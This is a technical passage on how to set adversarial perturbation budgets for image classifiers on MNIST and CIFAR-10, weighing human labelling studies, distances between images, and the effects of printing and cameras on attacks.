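An attack on a classifier can also distort the LPIPS score. appliedAI tested this by comparing adversarial images with images carrying perturbations made for other photographs. The two sets looked similar, but LPIPS rated the adversarial images as farther from their originals when it used the same kind of network as the attacked classifier. With two other networks, the effect nearly vanished for PGD but remained for attacks that move brightness between neighbouring pixels. appliedAI concluded that human surveys are still necessary. SSIM and LPIPS are good enough for choosing which images to show to people, but not for certifying that a budget is invisible.

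### Small perturbations that change people's answers

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether noise designed to fool networks also affects people. Its 38 participants had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. The perturbations had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, which is large enough to notice, and pushed ten networks towards the wrong answer. Each image appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns to interrupt the viewer's processing of it. The control images had the same noise added upside down, which hardly affected the networks.

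People made more mistakes with the adversarial noise than with the flipped noise. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same experiment and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. In a further condition at 40/255, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane a cat or a dog. They chose the class favoured by the noise more often than chance, so the noise did more than make the images harder to recognise.

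Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled hurried viewers without changing the true class, because people with unlimited time generally still see the original object. Their evidence is fairly informal, as they invite readers to look at the pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 people unlimited time with the cats and dogs, and the error rate was still 13.5% with adversarial noise, against 8.9% with the flipped noise. They concede that the adversarial noise may simply cover up parts of the animal that people need to see.

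Their main experiments used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and no time limit. In each of three experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of one photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment, the photograph showed neither a cat nor a truck, and the noise pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the version pushed towards the class they were asked about slightly more often than chance, even at 2/255. At that size, they did so in 52% of trials in this experiment, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that was not used to design the noise.

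People made few errors when they classified single images, even at 16/255, so the 52% result at 2/255 does not mean that the noise changed the labels they would give. But if viewers couldn't distinguish the two versions at all, they would have chosen the answer the noise favored 50% of the time. Some information about the difference must therefore reach some viewers at 2/255, whether or not they consciously notice it. This makes it hard to defend a claim that nobody can perceive any change at 8/255.

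Noise optimized against an adversarially trained network has larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) showed 119 people photographs of animals for 200 milliseconds and asked them to pick one of nine categories. With an ℓ2 size of 30, this noise made people give a different category about 90% of the time. When the noise was designed to produce a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Noise optimized against an ordinary network had very little effect. The paper calls these short routes from one category to another "wormholes".

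Longer exposures, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference. The network's training budget mattered more. Networks trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 produced the most effective noise, while a budget of 1 gave much weaker effects and a budget of 10 was somewhat less efficient.

An ℓ2 size of 30 is small compared with the distance between typical photographs, which is about 130, and by the paper's estimate, people's answers are stable under random noise up to 30. But it is large compared with the usual budgets. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, it changes each value by about 20/255, while a perturbation within 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of at most 12.2. The experiment therefore doesn't show that perturbations within 8/255 change labels.

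It does show that a defender who tests a budget with random noise or attacks on ordinary networks may conclude that labels are safe when a better-chosen perturbation of the same size would change them. Label tests should therefore include noise optimized against adversarially trained networks. The low error rate at 16/255 is also less reassuring, because Veerabadran and colleagues chose their networks for accuracy rather than robustness.

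The 90% figure doesn't directly give ε*(x). The nine answer options didn't include "none of these", so some changed answers may be guesses about unreadable images. The 60% figure is better evidence of a new meaning, because people chose a specific target far more often than guessing would explain. But it is an average over all answers, and some images had as few as two viewers. Finding ε*(x) for a particular image would require enough viewers to establish a majority and a search for the smallest perturbation that changes the majority's label.

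## Setting the budget for MNIST

Tramèr and colleagues ran a similar search on handwritten digits. They changed MNIST images by at most 0.3 per pixel, the usual ℓ∞ budget, and people read about a quarter of the hand-edited images as a different digit. A budget meant to preserve an image's meaning shouldn't allow that, although there was a fairly good reason to think 0.3 was safe.

### Where 0.3 comes from

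Towards Data Science's blog post *Adversarial Examples* calls 0.3 the most common ℓ∞ value for MNIST, but nobody seems to have derived it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method and used it for adversarial training on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues cite that paper for the idea of using an ℓ∞ ball. They write that the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity, but they train and test on MNIST at 0.3 without defending the value in their main text. They also invited other researchers to attack their network, which probably helped make 0.3 the convention as robustness on MNIST became a standard benchmark.

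A budget of 0.3 does work well as a benchmark. At 0.3, the fast gradient sign method cuts an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while the adversarially trained network stays near 90% under much stronger attacks. These results show only that 0.3 separates defended networks from undefended ones, not how people see the perturbed images.

People can see the noise because most of an MNIST image is plain black background. A Towards Data Science article describes blending a 0 with a 1 while staying within 0.3 of the original, which gave a result so odd that some viewers might take it for an abstract symbol. A limit of 0.2 gave similar results. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) had already described the perturbations that fool simple linear classifiers on MNIST as "very perceptible", and reported that enlarging the images made no difference.

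The usual argument for a large MNIST budget is that nearly black-and-white digits stay readable when perturbed. *QShield* still gives this reason in 2026, but for a budget of only 32/255, or about 0.125, so the same argument can be used to support very different budgets.

### Cutting at 0.5

Suppose a program turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a pixel from 0.1 to at most 0.4, which the program still turns black, or lower one from 0.9 to no less than 0.6, which it still turns white. The attacker can change the output only for pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8. MNIST has few of these, mostly along the edges of strokes, so the program recovers nearly the same black-and-white digit whatever the attacker does.

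An attacker with budget ε can push a pixel across 0.5 only if its original value is between 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. A black pixel can rise to at most ε and a white one can fall to no less than 1 − ε, so the attacker must leave a contrast of at least 1 − 2ε between them.

| Budget | Pixels that can cross 0.5 | Contrast left between black and white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
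| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | all | 0 |

A comparison by Tramèr and colleagues suggests that reducing images to black and white can make a classifier much more robust. Under attack at a budget of 0.3, a model called ABS keeps the original label on 8% of digits, while Binary-ABS, a version that adds this step, keeps it on 77%.

However, the argument only shows that the original digit can be recovered, and people don't read digits by thresholding pixels at 0.5. A grey stroke of brightness 0.3 on a black background is easy to see, but the program deletes it. People see a noisy 3 if the attacker scatters grey over the whole image, but they may well see an 8 if the attacker uses the same grey to close the left side of the 3.

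Experiments with attacks designed to fool networks can fail to show this. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, people classified altered digits about as accurately as the originals even when the attack changed pixels by up to 0.7. But that attack chose pixels for their effect on a network, without favouring changes that form a convincing stroke.

### The same budget on Fashion-MNIST

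Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothes, shoes and bags. Wen, Rios and Itti (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, call a budget of 0.3 "very high noise" on this dataset and write that it makes the images difficult to classify, even for people. They prefer budgets of at most 0.15, though mainly because programs that look for tampering would catch larger changes.

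This is their impression from looking at examples, not the result of a label test, but it is what we would expect from the cutting argument. Images of shaded fabric have many pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, so cutting at 0.5 would destroy much of the picture even without an attack. A shared file format and pixel count therefore can't justify using one dataset's budget for another.

The problem might not show up in accuracy figures either. When Wen and colleagues trained an ordinary network on both clean and perturbed Fashion-MNIST images, it reached 89.5% accuracy on clean images and 95.0% on images perturbed at 0.3, which they consider hard to read. The likely reason is an effect that Mądry and colleagues call label leaking. The fast gradient sign method produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can overfit to them. The network may, in effect, learn to identify the label from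 the perturbation.

### Editing digits until people read them differently

Testing whether a perturbation budget of 0.3 preserves the human label requires trying to change that label within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues did this both automatically and by hand.

The automated method starts with a test digit and a target digit that it could plausibly become. The target for a 1, for example, is always a 7 or a 4. The program makes variants of training images of the target digit by rotating them up to 20 degrees, shifting them up to 6 pixels, shearing them up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. It looks for the variant closest to the test digit, then moves every pixel of the test digit towards that variant by no more than ε. The method doesn't use a classifier, so the same images can test any model. The team made 100 images with ε = 0.3 and 100 with ε = 0.4.

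One member of the team made the 50 edits by hand, working on random test digits in an image editor that enforces the limit on each pixel.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two, so careless answers can't explain much of how people labeled the altered ones.

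| Share of digits with a new human label | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated edits | 21% | 37% |
| Edits by hand | 26% | 88% |

The samples are small, and the difference between 21% and 26% could easily be chance. The individual labels are also less reliable than the 70% rule makes them seem. Forty people each judged 50 altered digits, which gives 2,000 judgements spread over at least 350 digits, or fewer than six per digit on average.

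The jump from 26% to 88% is far too large for chance, though, and the contrast left at each budget plausibly explains it. At 0.3, an added stroke can reach a brightness of 0.3 while an erased one still has at least 0.7, so the old digit remains much brighter. At 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, and a person editing carefully can make the new shape nearly as strong as what is left of the old one.

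All four figures are best read as lower estimates of how many digits have a label-change distance ε*(x) within the budget, because better edits might change more labels. The team expected to be able to improve the automated method.

They also made 100 automated edits that limit the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) instead of the size of each change. The program finds the nearest variant with a different label, groups the pixels that differ by more than 0.5 into clusters, and tries every combination of clusters. An image-generating network then scores how much each result looks like a real digit. The edits changed the human label on 55% of the digits, and the successful ones altered about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would exclude these edits, because each of those pixels changes by more than 0.5.

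### What the classifiers made of the edited digits

The team then ran several classifiers on the automated edits that had changed the human label. The table lists each classifier's agreement with people alongside its standard robust accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, 0.3 | Agreement with people, 0.3 | Robust accuracy, 0.4 | Agreement with people, 0.4 |
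|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

The two classifiers with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 don't agree with people on a single one of these digits. Binary-ABS shows the weakness of cutting at 0.5 especially clearly, since the step that removes the attacker's noise also removes the grey strokes that people read. (The 16% in the last row shouldn't count against the adversarially trained network, because nobody claimed that it was robust at 0.4.)

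Each agreement figure at 0.3 is based on only about 21 digits, so the undefended network's 33% is about seven digits. The undefended network classifies edited digits poorly, though it keeps the original label less often than a defended network does.

The pattern also held across a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the networks' labels matched people's labels for the edited digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so a smaller budget reduces the problem without removing it. The problem also extends further beyond the training budget than robustness does. A network trained at 0.2 too often keeps the original digit's label on edits of 0.3 and above, although it has almost no robust accuracy at those sizes.

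The clearest case is the classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade edits. On all 100 automated edits at that budget, including the unsuccessful ones, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. Both rates of agreement with people match the shares of edits that failed to change the human label, so the classifier seems to have agreed with people mainly where the edit hadn't worked.

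The human results also limit the robust accuracy that a good classifier should reach. A classifier that agrees with people about every image will answer 8 when an edit turns a 3 into an 8, and the usual formula for robust accuracy counts that as an error. If people relabel at least 26% of digits at 0.3, this classifier can score at most about 74% there. At 0.4, it can score at most about 12%. If a classifier is proven to score 87% at 0.4, then for roughly three quarters of the digits or more, it must give the wrong answer to some permitted edit.

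The ceiling at 0.3 is estimated from a small sample, and attacks such as PGD may not find the edits that a person would. Even so, the 89.3% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured at 0.3 is probably too high to be a good sign. They came close to noticing the problem when they reported that their MNIST network remained quite accurate under ℓ2 perturbations of size 4.5, which they said were large enough to confuse even a person.

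Results from an earlier study suggest the same flaw in the scoring. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) trained networks to be less sensitive to small changes in each pixel, then attacked them by altering a limited share of the pixels. People were more likely to see the target digit in images made to fool these networks than in images made to fool ordinary ones. The attack had often produced a reasonable picture of the target digit, but a network that read it that way was still marked wrong because the original label hadn't changed.

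### Why an overly robust classifier still does well on the test set

A classifier that ignores changes people care about loses little accuracy on MNIST's own test set, although we would expect it to lose more. Tramèr and colleagues explain this in two steps.

First, the excessive budget must be consistent with the training data. If two training images with different labels lay within ε of each other, no classifier could label both correctly and also keep its label constant over a ball of radius ε around each. MNIST's classes are far enough apart that this doesn't happen. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and even an unlimited number of them might never include a 3 with a faint grey stroke closing it into an 8.

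Second, the data must contain some feature that predicts the label and stays stable under perturbations large enough to change the label a human would give. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features, and their example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In handwriting generally, this number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since it depends on the pen and the size of the writing. In MNIST, it is fairly predictive of an 8, and it barely changes under any perturbation of up to 0.4 because few pixels start close enough to 0.5 to cross it.

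They make the argument exact with an artificial task. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature is x₁ = z/2, and people decide the class by its sign. A second feature x₂ is also +1 or −1, but in the world at large it matches z only slightly more than half the time. Collecting a tidy dataset removes unusual cases, and this raises the match to

P(x₂ = z) = ½ · (1 + 1/(1 + α))

for some small α. With α = 0.1, that is about 95.5%. (The full version adds weak noise features and a few wrong labels, which don't affect the point.)

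A classifier that looks only at x₂ is right about 95.5% of the time on the tidy dataset. No change smaller than 1 can flip the sign of x₂, so its robust accuracy is still 95.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. But x₁ is only ±0.5, so a change just above 0.5 reverses the class that people see. If an attacker flips the sign of x₁ and leaves x₂ alone, the classifier still predicts the old class, even though the input now belongs to the other one. Neither accuracy on the test set nor robust accuracy measures this error, because both use the original labels.

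One remedy is to make such features less useful during training. The team trained networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts the digit slightly and then adds noise within ε. Training became harder at large budgets, which is expected if the budget includes images of other digits. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

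### What 0.3 satisfies

A budget of 0.3 is far too large to keep changes invisible, and 0.2 looks too large as well. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and small changes are easier to notice against a plain black background. A defender who needs invisibility should therefore expect a visibility test to give a much lower limit. The same concern applies to using the MNIST budget for scanned forms or ballots, which are also mostly black and white.

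A norm budget covers every perturbation of the permitted size, including a carefully drawn stroke. Under semantic consistency, 0.3 is therefore too large for at least a fifth to a quarter of the digits, and 0.4 is too large for nearly all of them. The customary argument is right only about the noise that attack algorithms usually produce, which leaves most digits readable at 0.3.

The study tested no budget below 0.3, so its results can't supply a replacement, but its editing method could be used to find one. People could edit digits at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and the budget would be the largest at which the share of digits with new labels stays below an agreed limit. Towards Data Science also supports setting different limits for different classes, since changes are easier to see in some digits than in others.

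## Setting the budget for CIFAR-10

The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, changes the label that people give some photographs, even though it is only about a tenth of the 0.3 used for MNIST. The most direct evidence of this appeared seven years after the best-known early use of that budget.

### Where 8/255 comes from

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 in 2017, using seven PGD steps of size 2/255. They may not have been the first to use this budget, and they give no reason for it when describing their experiments. Two other papers used larger budgets. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017), published a month later, trained at 0.05, or about 13/255. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) used 0.1, or 25.5/255, a value they took from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens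 and Szegedy.

Later papers have mostly copied 8/255 from earlier ones. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) say that their CIFAR-10 setup, with a budget of 0.031 (8/255 rounded), follows previous work. *SORA* (2026) gives the same justification. Researchers have also adopted 8/255 for attacks on larger photographs, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did this year.

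A decent reason to use 8/255 is that *RobustBench* ranks CIFAR-10 networks at this budget, and robust accuracies are comparable only when measured at the same budget. But that only makes 8/255 convenient for comparing networks. *SORA* departs from 8/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale medical images, and uses 3/255 to avoid changing the true labels, a concern that also applies to CIFAR-10.

A budget copied from another paper can also be wrong if the pixel scales differ. Many programs normalize CIFAR-10 before training by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Vulnerability Under Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) uses means of 0.4914, 0.4822 and 0.4465 for red, green and blue, and standard deviations of about 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 stretches the scale fivefold, so a budget of 0.05 measured after normalization would be only about 2.6/255 on the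 original scale. Anyone who borrows a budget needs to check whether the paper measured it before or after normalization.

These statistics also show why the argument for a large MNIST budget doesn't apply to CIFAR-10. If all CIFAR-10 pixels were black or white, with a mean near 0.5, their standard deviation would be about 0.5. The actual standard deviation is about half that or less (other common estimates are near 0.25), so many values lie in the middle of the range. Thresholding pixels at 0.5 would therefore fail here, as it does on Fashion-MNIST.

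### What people see at 16/255 and above

Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed two upper limits for the range of budgets over which to test classifiers. They proposed 16/255 because they thought larger perturbations become visible, and 30/255 because they thought people would no longer recognize the class above that.

Both limits are the authors' own impressions. They show a few photographs perturbed by PGD and describe the noise at 16/255 as "barely detectable" and the class at 30/255 as "severely altered". They use the same limits for CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. The limit for semantic consistency is questionable there, because several classes are closely related, such as oaks and maples, and a smaller change might turn one into another.

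Sharif and colleagues tested how well people could label CIFAR-10 images perturbed with a budget of 25.5/255. They took 100 photographs from the test set and used PGD to make two attacked versions of each against the robust network that Mądry and colleagues had published. After every PGD step, the program adjusted the image to raise its SSIM (a similarity score) with the original for one version, and to lower it for the other. Ninety-nine people recruited online then labelled 25 images each, choosing from the ten classes. Each person saw only originals, only high-similarity images or only low-similarity ones, so nobody could recognize a photograph from having seen another version of it.

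People labelled 91% of the original images correctly, 79% of the high-similarity images and 36% of the low-similarity ones. Both attacks used the same ℓ∞ budget, but accuracy differed by 43 percentage points depending on how the program arranged the change. Even the attack designed to look like the original reduced accuracy by 12 points.

These figures measure how often people stopped choosing the original label, which is not quite the same as how often they saw a different class. The participants had no "none of these" option, and their average confidence fell from 4.45 out of 5 on the originals to 3.04 on the low-similarity images, so many of their wrong answers were probably guesses about pictures they couldn't recognize.

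A companion study fixed the ℓ2 size of the perturbation at 6, which the team chose by trial because they found no accepted limit in the literature. Spread evenly over a photograph's 3,072 values, this budget changes each value by about 28/255, so the two studies allow a similar amount of change overall. Accuracy was 93% on the originals, 89% on images that started from a high-similarity perturbation, and 57% on those that started from a low-similarity one. The difference between 93% and 89% was not statistically significant, so testing only the high-similarity attack would have made an ℓ2 budget of 6 look safe.

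The ℓ∞ budgets commonly used for CIFAR-10 do not cover small shifts and rotations. Sharif and colleagues give examples of shifted or rotated CIFAR-10 images that look much like the originals but differ from them by at least 0.87 in ℓ∞.

The team acknowledged that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people. The usual limit of 8/255 is less than a third of the size they tested, so their results don't show whether it is low enough to prevent people from being fooled.

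### Photographs that lose their label at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined whether people could still recognize the images that their network misclassified under attack at 8/255. Their network was very large and set a record at the time, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack.

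Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, choosing from the ten classes and marking their confidence in each answer as low or high. They also labelled the unattacked versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that can interpret images, labelled the attacked images as a fourth rater.

The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. All other images were invalid, including any for which only GPT-4 gave the original label. In total, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

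Those 727 images are about 7% of the test set. The usual budget already breaks semantic consistency for them, because it allows a change that left the panel unable to reliably recognize the original class.

The team described 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, as deceptive, meaning that most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest are ambiguous and don't clearly show any class. Only the deceptive images are evidence of a label-change distance ε*(x) of at most 8/255, and they come from about 2.8% of the test set. The benchmark counts the network's answer on each of them as an error, even though most of the people gave the same answer.

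Bartoldson and colleagues estimate average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.46%. The three people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images, and the team assumed that they would also be right on the other 7,371, which the network had classified correctly. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%. The human error rate of almost 10% is higher than the 7% share of invalid images because it averages individual mistakes, whereas an image counts as invalid only if nearly the whole panel gets it wrong.

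The 727 is best treated as a rough number. The panel had only three people, all of them researchers on the project who knew the dataset. Some of the 727 images may also have been hard to classify before AutoAttack changed them. The network's clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack. Average human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unattacked ones, which means that people got only about 85% to 89% of the unattacked versions right. However, the team reports that the original classes of its deceptive examples are much clearer in the unattacked photographs.

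Other features of the study make the number too low. An image of a horse still counts as valid if two people see a dog and the third confidently sees a horse. By my calculation from the team's totals, the average person labelled about 83% of the valid images correctly. GPT-4's votes could only move images from invalid to valid. More importantly, AutoAttack searches for changes that fool the network, so a search for changes that fool people might succeed on more photographs. Nobody checked the 7,371 images on which the attack failed, so the study would have missed any invariance examples among them.

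The estimated share of affected photographs would have to be very wrong for the true share to be zero, and the results of Gaziv and colleagues, who used noise designed against adversarially trained networks, give reason to expect that some photographs are affected. Since 2017, attacks on better networks have become better at finding the changes that matter to people, but the distance at which a photograph's correct label changes hasn't shrunk.

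As on MNIST, even a network that always agreed with people would therefore have a robust accuracy well below 100% at 8/255. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, their network's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%. They also fitted formulas to the results of many training runs and estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect training data. This is close to the human figure of 90.46%, which is suggestive, but the formulas extrapolate far beyond any network the team trained.

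Removing invalid images makes the benchmark fairer, but it doesn't make 8/255 a better budget. The list of invalid images also depends on which network AutoAttack attacked, because it might change the images differently when attacking another one. Training may have the same problem. When the team tried the weaker 10-step training attack on a test photograph of a horse, the result looked like a horse, a dog or something in between. If the attack does the same to training images, the network learns labels that no longer fit.

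The evidence is easier to weigh with the sizes in order:

| ℓ∞ size | Reported effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 727 of 10,000 images invalid | Three people and GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues |
| 16/255 | Noise "barely detectable" | Authors' impression, Bouniot and colleagues |
| 25.5/255 | People label 36% or 79% correctly, against 91% for originals | 99 people, Sharif and colleagues |
| 30/255 | Class "severely altered" | Authors' impression, Bouniot and colleagues |
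| 32/255 | Hurried viewers make 4 to 9 points more errors than with flipped noise | 38 people, larger photographs, Elsayed and colleagues |

The impressions support a larger budget than the tests do. If perturbations of 8/255 can turn one animal into another, it is hard to see how noise at 16/255 could be barely detectable, unless the impressions come from perturbations that happen to be harmless. A few example images can't rule out more damaging perturbations of the same size. The table also has a large gap because neither study of CIFAR-10 labels tested people on perturbations between 8/255 and 25.5/255.

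### Distances between photographs

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest such distance is 0.212, or 54/255, within the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.220 between test and training images. The corresponding figures for MNIST are 0.737 and 0.812. The CIFAR-10 distances might seem to justify a much larger budget.

If any two images with different labels are at least 2r apart, a classifier can label each input with the class of the nearest image. When an attacker moves an image x by at most ε, the result is within ε of x's class and at least 2r − ε from every other class. As long as ε is less than r, x's class is still the closest, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

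For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, more than three times the customary budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier can in principle be both highly accurate and robust at the usual budgets. To show that a neural network can achieve both, they trained one with access to the test images. It reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% under attack at a budget of 0.031.

This settles whether the dataset's own labels contradict the budget, but it doesn't show that the budget preserves human labels. If a network keeps the original label on 99.99% of images under any attack within 8/255, it must also keep it on nearly all the deceptive images an attack could produce. It would then be wrong in the same way as the provably robust MNIST classifier.

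The distance between photographs is a poor guide because the label-change distance ε*(x) covers every possible image, whereas CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000. The nearest photograph with a different label is just one way to change the class. If people agree with the dataset's labels, then

ε*(x) ≤ min { ‖x′ − x‖ : x′ is in the dataset and has a different label }

and the true value can be far smaller. The deceptive images lie within 0.031 of their originals, about a seventh of the smallest distance between differently labelled training photographs. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that there may be dogs that look like cats, but that standard datasets are too clean to include many of them. An attacker can make the missing images.

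Two separate photographs also differ in ways unrelated to class, such as background and lighting, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest difference anywhere in the image. An attacker can leave those aspects unchanged and alter only the features that people use to tell a horse from a dog.

These distances depend little on class. On average, a CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its nearest neighbour with a different label. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the average was 0.476. Similarly, *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images in its own class.

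A budget of 27/255 is too large for CIFAR-10. The image halfway between the two closest photographs with different labels is 27/255 from each. People can't give that image both labels, so a perturbation of this size can change the label people would give to at least one of the photographs.

*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) nonetheless uses r as the test distance when measuring how well classifiers withstand corruption such as noise, and notes that this value isn't based on whether people would notice the change. For CIFAR-10, the rule would give a budget slightly larger than 25.5/255, at which people classified 36% of the low-similarity images correctly. That may be acceptable for random noise, since people can often recognize images despite it, but it is far too large when an attacker chooses the perturbation.

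### What 8/255 satisfies

There seems to be no published test of whether people can see perturbations of 8/255 or 16/255 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Results on larger photographs are a reason for caution, because some information reached viewers even at 2/255. A defender who needs the perturbations to be invisible would have to run the test at the size at which people will see the images.

Under semantic consistency, 8/255 is too large for roughly 7% of the test photographs. Whether that share is tolerable depends on the application. The share can't be lower at 16/255, which some researchers train for, because that budget permits every perturbation that 8/255 permits and many more. A defender who wants a lower share could repeat the label test at 4/255 and 6/255, with more raters and a "none of these" option.

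| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | Nearly all black or white | Many intermediate values; channel means 0.49, 0.48 and 0.45 |
| Customary ℓ∞ budget | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Visibility at that budget | Plainly visible | Unproven; one team's impression puts the limit at 16/255 |
| Images with a new human label at that budget | 21–26% | About 3%, plus 4% ambiguous |
| Effect of a larger budget | 37–88% have a new label at 0.4 | People label 36–79% correctly at 0.1 |
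| Smallest distance between differently labelled training images | 0.737 | 0.212 |

The MNIST edits were designed to change the digit people saw, while AutoAttack was designed only to fool a network, so the percentages of images given new labels don't show that CIFAR-10's budget is safer by the same factor. A search designed to change what people see in CIFAR-10 photographs would probably find more that change class within 8/255.

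## Allowing for printing, lighting and cameras

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures assume that the classifier receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. Printing an image and then scanning or photographing it alters those values a little differently each time. It therefore helps to treat capture, written C earlier, as a random transformation T, drawn anew for each scan or photo. The change at the sensor is then T(x + δ) − T(x), with the same draw of T in both terms.

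Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, model the capture of flat images as T(x) = Ax + b. The matrix A covers effects that rescale, move or mix pixel values, and b covers anything added on top. Subtracting gives

T(x + δ) − T(x) = Aδ

How the perturbation changes at the sensor depends only on A, because b cancels. A lamp that brightens the whole image by a fixed amount therefore doesn't affect it.

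### What each stage does to the change

A black-and-white laser printer has no grey toner, so it imitates grey by dithering, or scattering black dots that the eye blends with the white paper. In the 2025 ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues, the printer placed 1,200 dots per inch and the images had 200 pixels per inch, so each pixel covered 6 by 6 dots. If the printer had treated every pixel separately, it could have produced only 37 shades, about 7/255 apart. A change of 4/255 might then add no dots, while a change of 16/255 would add about two. Real dithering also spreads dots across neighbouring pixels, which keeps the average shade of an area roughly right but distorts individual pixels.

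Blur mixes neighbouring pixels. If it replaces each pixel with the average of a 2-by-2 block, a perturbation that raises all four pixels by 16/255 is unchanged, but one that raises two and lowers the other two by the same amount disappears. Distance has a similar effect, because when an object looks half as wide to the camera, each sensor pixel averages four of the original pixels. Misalignment by half a pixel averages adjacent columns or rows, while a whole-pixel shift preserves the perturbation but moves it away from the position it was designed for.

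Lighting can also multiply pixel values, which scales the change at the sensor. Athalye and colleagues allow for a factor between 0.5 and 2 when they plan attacks on real objects. Unless some pixels reach pure black or white, a change of 16/255 at the source could then arrive as anything from 8/255 to 32/255, so the change at the sensor can exceed the budget at the source.

Sensor noise belongs to b, so it can obscure the perturbation but doesn't shrink it. The same team allows for noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, or 25.5/255, which is larger than most of the perturbations. An attack can still work because the noise changes pixels in unrelated directions, while the perturbation changes them all in ways that favour the same wrong answer.

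In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio simulated several of these effects separately on 1,000 photographs perturbed by 16/255. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with two of the three methods and fewer than 20% of those made with the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of the attacks that build a perturbation in many small steps.

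### Attacks that plan for capture

An attacker who knows roughly what capture will do can prepare for it. Athalye and colleagues introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation. It looks for an altered image x′ that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class yₜ after an average capture:

maximize over x′: E_T[ log P(yₜ | T(x′)) ] − λ · E_T[ d(T(x′), T(x)) ]

P is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class, and d is a colour distance that roughly follows human perception. The number λ sets how heavily the method penalizes large changes. At each step, the program draws a batch of random transformations, computes which change to the image would help most on average across them, and adjusts the image slightly in that direction.

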